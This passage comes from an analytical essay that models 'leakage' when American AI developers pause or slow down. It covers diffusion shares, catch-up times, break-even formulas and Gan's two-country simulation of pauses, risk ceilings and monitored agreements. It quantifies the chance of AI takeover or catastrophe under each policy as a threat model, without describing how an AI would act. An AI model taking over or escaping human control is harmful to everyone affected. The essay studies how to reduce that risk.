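| Diffusion share | 0, 0.5 or 0.8 | Judged |
| Catch-up time | 6.0, 8.3 or 12.1 months | Modelled, from the two inputs above |
| Speed of each country's research | Constant | Judged |
| China's reaction to the halt | None | Judged |

With a diffusion share of 0.5, catching up takes 8.3 months, or 35% of the halt. The frontier moves at half speed for the remaining 65%, so leakage is 33%. Leakage is very different under the other two shares.

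| Diffusion share | Leakage | Frontier's advance in 24 months | Delay at the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 18.0 months of normal progress | 6.0 months |
| 0.5 | 33% | 7.8 months | 16.2 months |
| 0.8 | 10% | 2.4 months | 21.6 months |

The AI Futures Project writes that domestic measures can gain "at most a year or so". This is shorter than the 16-month delay because the group counts only the time for which the United States can slow down without losing to China. In the middle case, the halt delays the frontier by 16 months, but American companies lead for only the first 8.3 months of the halt and are 7.8 months behind by the end. About half of the ground they lose is therefore lost after China takes the lead. Someone who cares only about when dangerous systems arrive would interpret the 33% differently from someone who cares about which country builds them.

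The length of the lead also affects leakage, though less than the diffusion share does. A lead of 12 months, Amodei's upper figure, gives much lower leakage than the four to eight months the AI Futures Project uses.

| Diffusion share | 4-month lead | 6-month lead | 8-month lead | 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83% | 75% | 67% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 33% | 27% | 15% |
| 0.8 | 13% | 10% | 7% | 0% |

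Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart, which makes its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. A Chinese lab would then do its own research at about 53% of the American speed, compared with the one-third implied by the ninefold gap between the two countries. The method that gave a diffusion share of a little over one half for the country gives only about a quarter for such a lab, which is a reason to consider shares below one half. Leakage would be 53% instead of 33%.

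The comparison between labs may be better if American companies normally work separately and learn little from each other, while the national comparison is better if ideas move quickly among them. Staff do move between American labs, and the labs' models rarely stay far apart, so one half remains a reasonable central value, though Parrack's figure is a good reason not to treat it as cautious.

A shorter halt would leak far less, as in the earlier example of a one-year pause. In Gan's simulation, with a diffusion share of about 0.8, the chance of a catastrophe is 80% if both countries race. A 12-month halt by the leader alone lowers it to 29%, and the same halt by both countries lowers it to 27%. Leakage in risk is therefore also low, at about 4%, as long as the danger ends when the first country reaches the final milestone.

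### How the main assumptions move the result

Constant speed is the least realistic assumption, because both countries keep adding chips. Gan's full model accounts for this growth. Solving its equations for a 24-month halt, with the same lead and three diffusion shares, gives leakage of 75%, 44% and 18%. As before, these are shares of 24 months of normal progress.

Growing compute makes no difference when the diffusion share is 0, because China then repeats the American path six months late. At higher shares it raises leakage, because China reaches each new level of capability many months after American companies would have, and by then its compute has doubled at least once more. Slower growth would have a smaller effect. In the projection that ronbodkin uses, compute grows about 180% a year, so it doubles roughly every eight months instead of Gan's six.

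In Gan's model, an unrestrained leader needs 18 months to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. With a diffusion share of 0, China would reach that milestone just as the American halt ended. Leakage of 75% would then mean that the United States had delayed the milestone by six months and reached it after China. The same halt would be much less dangerous, even with the same leakage, if it came several years before such systems were possible.

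The date at which they become possible is uncertain. In ronbodkin's version of the AI Futures Project's model, top-expert AI arrives in June 2027 if AI quickly gets better at judging which research results have real value, and in February 2029 if it improves more slowly. That assumption alone shifts the baseline by 20 months, almost as long as the halt.

A deliberate Chinese sprint would raise leakage further. If China doubled its research compute on the day the halt began, for example by taking chips away from customers, its own research would become 41% faster under the square-root rule. If speeds were otherwise constant, leakage would rise from 33% to 52% in the middle case and from 10% to 16% at the highest diffusion share. At a diffusion share of 0, it would reach 116%, so the frontier would end up further ahead than if the United States had never stopped.

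Parrack also considers the objection that China might pool its compute when American companies can't. Pooling would add no chips, but it would let one Chinese project run experiments that need more compute than any single company there has. Like a sprint, this would increase leakage, though nobody has estimated by how much. If China instead stopped as soon as it drew level, leakage would be zero.

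Chips released by American companies would probably matter less. The five developers in Epoch AI's table had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If they gave up half of that compute, and Chinese buyers took the 9% to 16% given by the earlier market formula, China would gain about 280,000 to 490,000 H100-equivalents. That would increase its compute by 15% to 26% and speed up its research by 7% to 12%. Leakage in the middle case would rise from 33% to between 36% and 38%. Export controls should keep the increase in leakage below this, and the increase would disappear if American companies had to keep their chips and use them to serve customers.

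American compute would also keep growing during the halt. The AI Futures Project lists two other advantages that companies could build up under a rule that forced them to serve only customers. They could stockpile training data, and their engineers could keep finding cheaper ways to run models. All three would leave leakage at month 24 unchanged but help American companies catch up afterwards, so leakage measured at a later milestone could be much lower.

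### A short form for reporting an estimate

Most disagreements about these figures would be easier to settle if people who quote a leakage rate also gave their definition, the baseline, the date of measurement, a range, and the input that moves the result most. People most often leave out the last, even though it shows where new evidence would help. A better measure of the American lead would narrow the estimate for the halt only a little, because changing the lead from four to eight months moves the central figure by 11 percentage points, whereas changing the diffusion share from 0.8 to 0 moves it by 65.

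| | Anthropic's six-week delay | 24-month American halt |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Leakage in frontier progress when one firm delays one pretraining run | Leakage in frontier progress when all American developers stop |
| Baseline | The run starts in November, other research continues, and OpenAI has the same setbacks | Both countries continue at their present speed under present export controls |
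| Date | When dangerous capabilities arrive | End of the halt |
| Range | 0% if Anthropic leads by more than three days, 100% if it does not lead; rivals undo three days at most | 10% to 75%, with a central value of 33%, or 44% if compute keeps growing; a Chinese sprint could exceed this |
| Input that moves it most | Whether Anthropic is in front | The share of Chinese progress that comes from American developers |

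## How the estimate changes recommendations

A leakage estimate matters to a decision only if a different figure would change that decision. An analyst can look for the tipping point by comparing the danger that a slowdown removes with the danger that rivals add. Suppose that a unit of AI development carries a risk *c* when the restrained developer does it and *o* when a rival does it. If the developer cuts one unit and rivals add *L* units, where *L* is leakage in activity, total risk falls only if *L·o* is smaller than *c*, or

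*L < c ÷ o*

The break-even leakage is 100% if rivals are as careful as the restrained developer, 50% if they are twice as dangerous, and 25% if they are four times as dangerous.

Leakage in activity from an American slowdown is likely to be 5% to 25%. Even at 25%, Chinese development would have to be more than four times as dangerous as American development before the slowdown raised total risk. If a single lab slows down by giving up chips and its rivals buy 62% of them, the slowdown raises total risk once the rivals are more than 1.6 times as dangerous as the lab. A lab that keeps its chips frees almost nothing for rivals, so its slowdown would not raise total risk, however careless they are.

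Nobody has measured how dangerous one developer's work is compared with another's. In his model of two countries, Gan assumes that the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader. By his equations, after 18 months the follower's systems would be about 2.2 times as dangerous as the leader's at the same capability, which puts the break-even leakage at 46%. Labs' estimates of this ratio deserve some suspicion, since each lab has a reason to think its rivals are more careless than it is.

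### Lost growth and a lost lead

AI development also brings benefits, and a slowdown delays them. Let *b* be the benefit of a unit of development, in the same units as risk. If the rivals' extra work is just as useful, the world loses *b(1 − L)*. Let *v* be the value of each unit of lead that the restrained developer loses. Its lead shrinks by the unit it gives up and by the *L* units that rivals add, at a cost of *v(1 + L)*. The slowdown is then worthwhile only if

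*L < (c − b − v) ÷ (o − b + v)*

This holds as long as the denominator is positive. The table shows the break-even leakage when *b* is half of *c* and *v* is a quarter of *c*.

| What the decision counts | Rivals equally dangerous | Twice as dangerous | Four times as dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk only | 100% | 50% | 25% |
| Risk and lost growth | 100% | 33% | 14% |
| Risk and lost lead | 60% | 33% | 18% |
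| All three | 33% | 14% | 7% |

Lost growth makes no difference when rivals are equally dangerous, because the development they replace restores benefits and dangers in the same proportion. A lost lead counts against the slowdown in every column. When the developer counts all three and rivals are twice as dangerous, the break-even leakage is 14%. That is inside the range for an American slowdown, so a better estimate of leakage could change the advice. If *b* and *v* together exceed *c*, the developer should not slow down even with no leakage.

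The value of a lead is hard to estimate. It can include military strength, the option of slowing down later, and influence over other companies, since Amodei thinks a leading company can do more to move others towards good practice. A lead that China could erase by stealing a model's weights is worth less. If a lab wants to stay ahead only because its rivals are careless, adding a separate value for the lead counts their carelessness twice, because *o* already includes it.

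Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, offers a way to measure growth and risk in the same unit. In his simplest model, a single planner should keep using AI for as long as

*annual risk of extinction × value of a year of life ≤ annual growth*

In the United States, a year of life is worth about six times what a person consumes in a year. If AI raises growth to 10% a year, the planner should accept a risk of up to 10 ÷ 6, or about 1.7% a year. That figure can serve as *b* for a year of development. If the year carries a 10% risk and rivals are twice as dangerous, counting lost growth lowers the break-even leakage only from 50% to 45%. At a 3% risk, it falls to 31%. If the risk is below 1.7%, slowing down does more harm than good.

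Lost growth is almost negligible for anyone who accepts the AI Futures Project's illustrative 75% risk over 18 months, but it matters much more for people who put the risk at a few percent.

Medical progress could make delay more harmful. In a second model, Jones estimates the largest one-off risk of extinction that society should accept in order to adopt AI. Under a common assumption about how quickly extra consumption loses its value, that risk is 4.9% if AI only speeds up growth and 29% if it also halves the death rate. These figures compare adopting AI with never adopting it, so the loss from a delay of a year or two is much smaller.

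### What a single decision-maker assumes

Jones's planner has no rivals, so the danger ends when the planner stops using AI, and leakage is zero by assumption. Jones acknowledges that he is setting aside how anyone could achieve a shutdown.

That assumption can change the recommendation. Jones considers two hypothetical levels of annual extinction risk. At 1%, in the version of the model most favourable to growth, the planner should run AI for 40 years and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. At 2%, the planner should stop at once. But if the planner governs only one country, and rivals recreate a share of the risk it avoids while keeping the growth for themselves, stopping avoids less risk for the same sacrifice. At 2%, the advice to stop would reverse if rivals recreated more than about 17% of the avoided risk.

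*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) studies how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that may turn out to be harmful. Some industries could not switch back after a disaster, so it is best to adopt the technology in a few industries first and learn from them. Each year without a disaster makes one look less likely, so more industries can then adopt it. If the possible damage is large, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly, because the damage grows with its power. Private firms adopt too quickly when they bear only part of the damage.

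The model has many firms but one regulator, and no foreign economy. It also differs from an AI slowdown in two ways that affect leakage. Its technology improves at a fixed rate however few industries use it, so slower adoption doesn't slow progress at the frontier. And the technology damages only the industries that use it, so an industry that doesn't adopt it is fully protected. That assumption fits a harm such as schools becoming dependent on chatbots that turn out to hinder learning, but not a loss of control over AI, which could start in one country and harm all the others.

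Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only the interests of people alive today. They lose from a catastrophe, but they also lose from waiting, because they go on dying of causes that superintelligence might cure. In one of his models, the best delay is

*(1 ÷ r) × ln(p(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁))*

Here *p* is the risk of launching today and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The annual death rate is *m₀* before the launch and *m₁* after a successful one. Bostrom sets *m₀* at 1 in 40 and *m₁* at 1 in 1,400. If the risk starts at 20% and safety work halves it every year, the formula gives a delay of about 2.6 years.

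The formula gives the best delay for the world, but a country acting alone would have to stop for much longer to produce that delay. If half of China's progress comes from American labs, the earlier constant-speed formula implies that the United States would have to stop for almost four and a half years. China would take the lead after 8.3 months, so it would probably carry out the eventual launch and the safety work before it.

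After presenting the models, Bostrom acknowledges that nobody has full control over timing and that a pause could push development towards "less scrupulous actors or less cooperative states". He finds a pause by the front-runner relatively attractive because it ends by itself when a competitor catches up, but he thinks current leads are too small to allow much of a pause.

Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines (2026)* also models a single frontier. When he later added a rival country, some policies that made the leader safer made the world more dangerous.

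### Two countries in one race

Gan's model covers the takeoff, the 18 months that an unrestrained leader needs to surpass human scientists in every field. In the model, using a capable system adds risk every month, and training a stronger one adds risk with each step in capability. A year of safety research at the leader's usual rate cuts both risks by almost two-thirds for every later system. Three-quarters of the danger falls in the second half of the capability scale, which an unrestrained leader crosses in the last three months of the takeoff.

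The follower starts six months behind and keeps racing whatever the leader does. Gan then compares several rules for the leader:

- A **risk ceiling** slows development just enough to keep the monthly danger below a limit, and moves the spare compute to safety.
- A **research lag** lets researchers use only models that are at least a certain number of months old.
- A **compute floor** fixes the shares of compute for the whole takeoff, in this case 5% for capability research, 25% for safety and the rest for customers.
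- A **12-month pause** comes at the start of the takeoff, with the compute going either to safety research or to customers.

The table gives the chance of a catastrophe. The middle columns split that chance by which country causes the catastrophe, and they may not add up exactly because of rounding. The figures in every column but the last are based on the assumption that the danger ends when either country finishes the takeoff.

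| Policy | World | Caused by leader | Caused by follower | World, if both countries stay dangerous until they finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-speed race | 80% | 67% | 13% | 99% |
| Risk ceiling | 97% | 49% | 47% | 99% |
| Research lag | 87% | 51% | 36% | 97% |
| 25% for safety, no slowdown | 57% | 41% | 16% | 99% |
| Compute floor | 41% | 11% | 31% | 86% |
| Pause, compute to customers | 71% | 53% | 18% | 96% |
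| Pause, compute to safety | 29% | 19% | 10% | 94% |

If there were no follower, the leader's risk would be 75% at full speed, 65% under the ceiling and 68% under the lag. A government that looked only at its own companies would conclude that both rules reduced risk. But with the follower racing, the ceiling raises the world's risk by 17 percentage points and the lag by seven.

Neither rule makes the follower work harder. Gan's model fixes the follower's research effort in advance, so leakage in activity is 0 in every row, and every policy in the table would pass the break-even test. The test is unreliable here because it treats the danger of a unit of development as fixed. In Gan's model, the danger also depends on how capable the systems are and how long they stay in use.

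The ceiling and the lag slow the leader mostly near the end, so the follower nearly catches up when the leader's systems are at their most capable. If the leader stopped, the follower would always need at least 9.9 months to catch up in the full-speed race, compared with at least 3.9 months under the lag and 1.5 under the ceiling. For a while, the world then has two sets of extremely capable systems instead of one, and the follower's are less safe.

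A pause at the start also lets the follower catch up, but at a much lower and less dangerous level of capability. The leader's compute quadruples during the pause. By Gan's equations, the leader then needs about 11 months to finish instead of 18, and spends about two months in the dangerous second half instead of three. The compute floor lengthens the takeoff to about 33 months, but only about four of those fall in the second half.

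How the leader uses its compute matters as much as how long it pauses. A 12-month pause leaves a 29% risk if the compute goes to safety research and a 71% risk if it all goes to serving customers. Putting a quarter of all compute into safety without slowing capability research leaves a 57% risk, which is lower than with the customer-only pause. The AI Futures Project's simplest emergency measure, a rule that all compute must serve customers, resembles that customer-only pause. The group would prefer to allow safety research too but thinks regulators would struggle to tell it apart from capability research.

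If both countries pause for 12 months, the risk is 27%, barely below the 29% for a one-sided pause. The follower causes only 10 of those 29 percentage points, so pausing it too removes little risk. But a joint pause can last longer. At 24 months it lowers the risk to 7%, whereas a one-sided pause of more than 12 months would put the follower in front.

These results favour early pauses partly because Gan assumes that a month of safety research is as productive at the start of the takeoff as at the end. Bostrom instead expects safety work to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study, so he recommends moving quickly until then and pausing just before deployment. If he is right, Gan's early pause would achieve less than the table suggests. Even in Gan's model, an early start is not always best. If the takeoff normally takes 36 months, the best one-sided pause begins almost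 15 months in and leaves a 49% risk.

### If the follower stays dangerous

Gan's main results assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from both, for example by using its AI to intervene defensively. In the last column of the table, the follower instead stays dangerous until it finishes its own takeoff. The risk after a one-sided pause then rises from 29% to 94%, and a 24-month joint pause loses most of its benefit.

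The ranking of policies changes too. The best option Gan reports is then for the leader to spend only 0.85% of its compute on capability research and 25% on safety, which leaves a 67% risk. Both countries would finish after almost four years, so the follower would have more time to learn about safety before its systems became very dangerous. Under the main assumption, the same policy is much worse than a pause.

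The follower's own caution greatly affects the risk in this case. If the follower learned about safety as fast as the leader, the risk after a one-sided pause would be 62% instead of 94%. If it still learned more slowly but adopted half of the leader's safety progress, the risk would be 47%. An American slowdown could therefore reduce risk considerably more if the resulting safety research were published than if it were kept secret.

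Someone who thinks the first country to finish will end the danger should care a lot about staying ahead. Otherwise, they should care more about making the follower safer. The leakage estimate can't show which view is right.

### Four recommendations compared

Estimates of the diffusion share, the share of Chinese progress that comes from American labs, vary more than estimates of any other important input, and they affect some recommendations far more than others.

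| Recommendation | What the figures measure | Diffusion share of about 0.8 | About 0.5 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lab pauses | Time until the nearest American rival catches up | Weeks to months | Weeks to months | Weeks to months |
| One country halts for 24 months | Leakage in frontier progress | 10% | 33% | 75% |
| Two countries agree to pause | How long the agreement can hold in Gan's example | 18.9 months | 2.5 to 8 months | Never starts |
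| Tighter security first | Time added to China's catch-up by halving diffusion | 4.4 months | 1.4 months | None |

The last row uses the simple constant-speed model with a six-month lead.

When a single lab is deciding whether to pause, China's dependence on American labs hardly matters, because the lab's nearest rivals are American. A better estimate of how much activity would shift to other actors would not change the decision much either, if the lab keeps its chips. Even if no activity shifts, the benefit is limited because the other labs carry on. In Gan's model of three labs, one that nearly stopped achieved about a quarter of what a common rule would. The decision therefore depends more on what the lab's lead is worth and whether others would follow. A lab that is unsure can keep its chips, use them for safety research, and resume development if no other lab pauses.

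The AI Futures Project thinks the United States should slow its own companies even if China refuses to slow down. A national slowdown would leave China less to copy, keep open the option of speeding up again, and provide experience that could help with a later international agreement. If American companies also used the time to improve their security, they could end up with a larger lead at the level of capability that matters most.

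In the group's worked example, third-party assessors estimate each company's risk and the government sets a limit. This lowers the chance of an AI takeover from 75% to about 40% while the United States stays ahead of China.

On the opposing side, Amodei rejects a halt partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". The AI Futures Project replies that the United States could speed up again, but this works only if the government notices in time that China is catching up. Under Gan's compute floor, the follower would always need at least 4.5 months to catch up with a leader that stopped, which gives the government some warning. But if the United States has already paused for as long as it can while keeping its lead, it has no margin left.

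Bostrom lists other ways for a moratorium to go wrong. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to support a later one. If it exempts national security, AI work may move to the military, where there is less public oversight. Chips and algorithms could also keep improving during the pause, so that progress afterwards is sudden and more dangerous.

Gan's results are another reason to object to the kind of rule the AI Futures Project called its ideal in August, a limit on each company's risk. This is close to Gan's risk ceiling, which raised the world's risk to 97%, although the group would relax its limit if China accelerated, while Gan's ceiling stays in place. By December the group had moved away from such rules for the time being. Lifland writes that the group disagrees with Amodei about how promising it is to cap research compute rather than block individual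 models, and links to a post arguing that limits based on risk assessments are not right for now. Gan's compute floor, which works much like a cap, did far better than his ceiling.

Members of the AI Futures Project also disagree about when to start slowing down. All are confident that a sharp slowdown would be good once AI can fully automate software engineering, which their median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030. Some think a sharp slowdown would clearly be good today, while others expect little or no benefit from one this early, but they all support a moderate trial now.

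The Institute for Progress (IFP) proposes a more conditional rule. The government would identify the kinds of automated AI research that are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. Only after crossing a threshold would companies have a reason to shift resources, either to wider use of existing AI or to making further automation safer. The rule would slow growth very little while AI stayed below the thresholds. But Gan's two versions of the pause suggest that, once a company crossed a threshold, the choice between wider use and safety research could matter a great deal.

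**An international agreement.** Countries that keep to an agreement don't undo each other's restraint, but the speed of a follower's own research still matters, because it determines how quickly a cheat could catch up. Gan works through an example in which each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it secretly resumes and nobody stops it. If its rival catches it in time, it gets 1.0. Cheating stops being attractive when the chance of being caught in time, *q*, satisfies

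*3.2(1 − q) + 1.0q ≤ 2.5*

which requires a *q* of about 32%.

Inspectors have to reach that 32% before the cheat catches up. Because compute keeps growing during the pause, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 5.7 months after two years. This leaves inspectors less time and makes monitoring more expensive. After 18.9 months in the example, monitoring costs more than the countries gain from cooperating, so they would no longer agree to continue.

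A follower that relies less on the leader can cheat faster, so the agreement lasts only 2.5 to 8 months when about half of the follower's progress comes from its own research. Evidence that China is largely self-sufficient would weaken the case for a one-sided halt, but it would also suggest that an agreement would be harder to keep.

Halving the cost of monitoring would keep the agreement going for more than a year in the cases where half of the progress is the follower's own. In the main case, it extends the agreement from 18.9 to 31.8 months, while requiring both countries to do the same safety research extends it to 25.5 months by making cooperation safer and therefore more valuable. Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, so these durations are better evidence of what would strengthen an agreement than of how long a real one would last.

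An agreement also has to end safely. The AI Futures Project warns that a long agreement could leave countries with huge amounts of spare compute, and that a breakdown could then lead to a very fast takeoff. Even so, it thinks an agreement could gain years or possibly decades, compared with about one year for an American rule.

Tightening security against theft and copying before a slowdown is useful even if no slowdown follows, and it doesn't require a developer to give up its lead. It lengthens a pause most when China depends heavily on American labs, which is also when a unilateral halt shifts the least development to other actors. If China depends very little on American labs, better security adds almost no time to a pause, though it would still make the sudden theft of a finished model less likely.

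Security can't replace a slowdown if Gan's figures are even roughly right. In his model of a full-speed race, the leader causes 67 of the 80 percentage points of risk, and keeping secrets from the follower doesn't make the leader's own systems safer. Halving diffusion lowers the risk after a 12-month pause only from 29% to 25%. The larger reduction, to 18%, comes from using the extra time to pause for longer, so a government that improved security but never slowed down would not get it.
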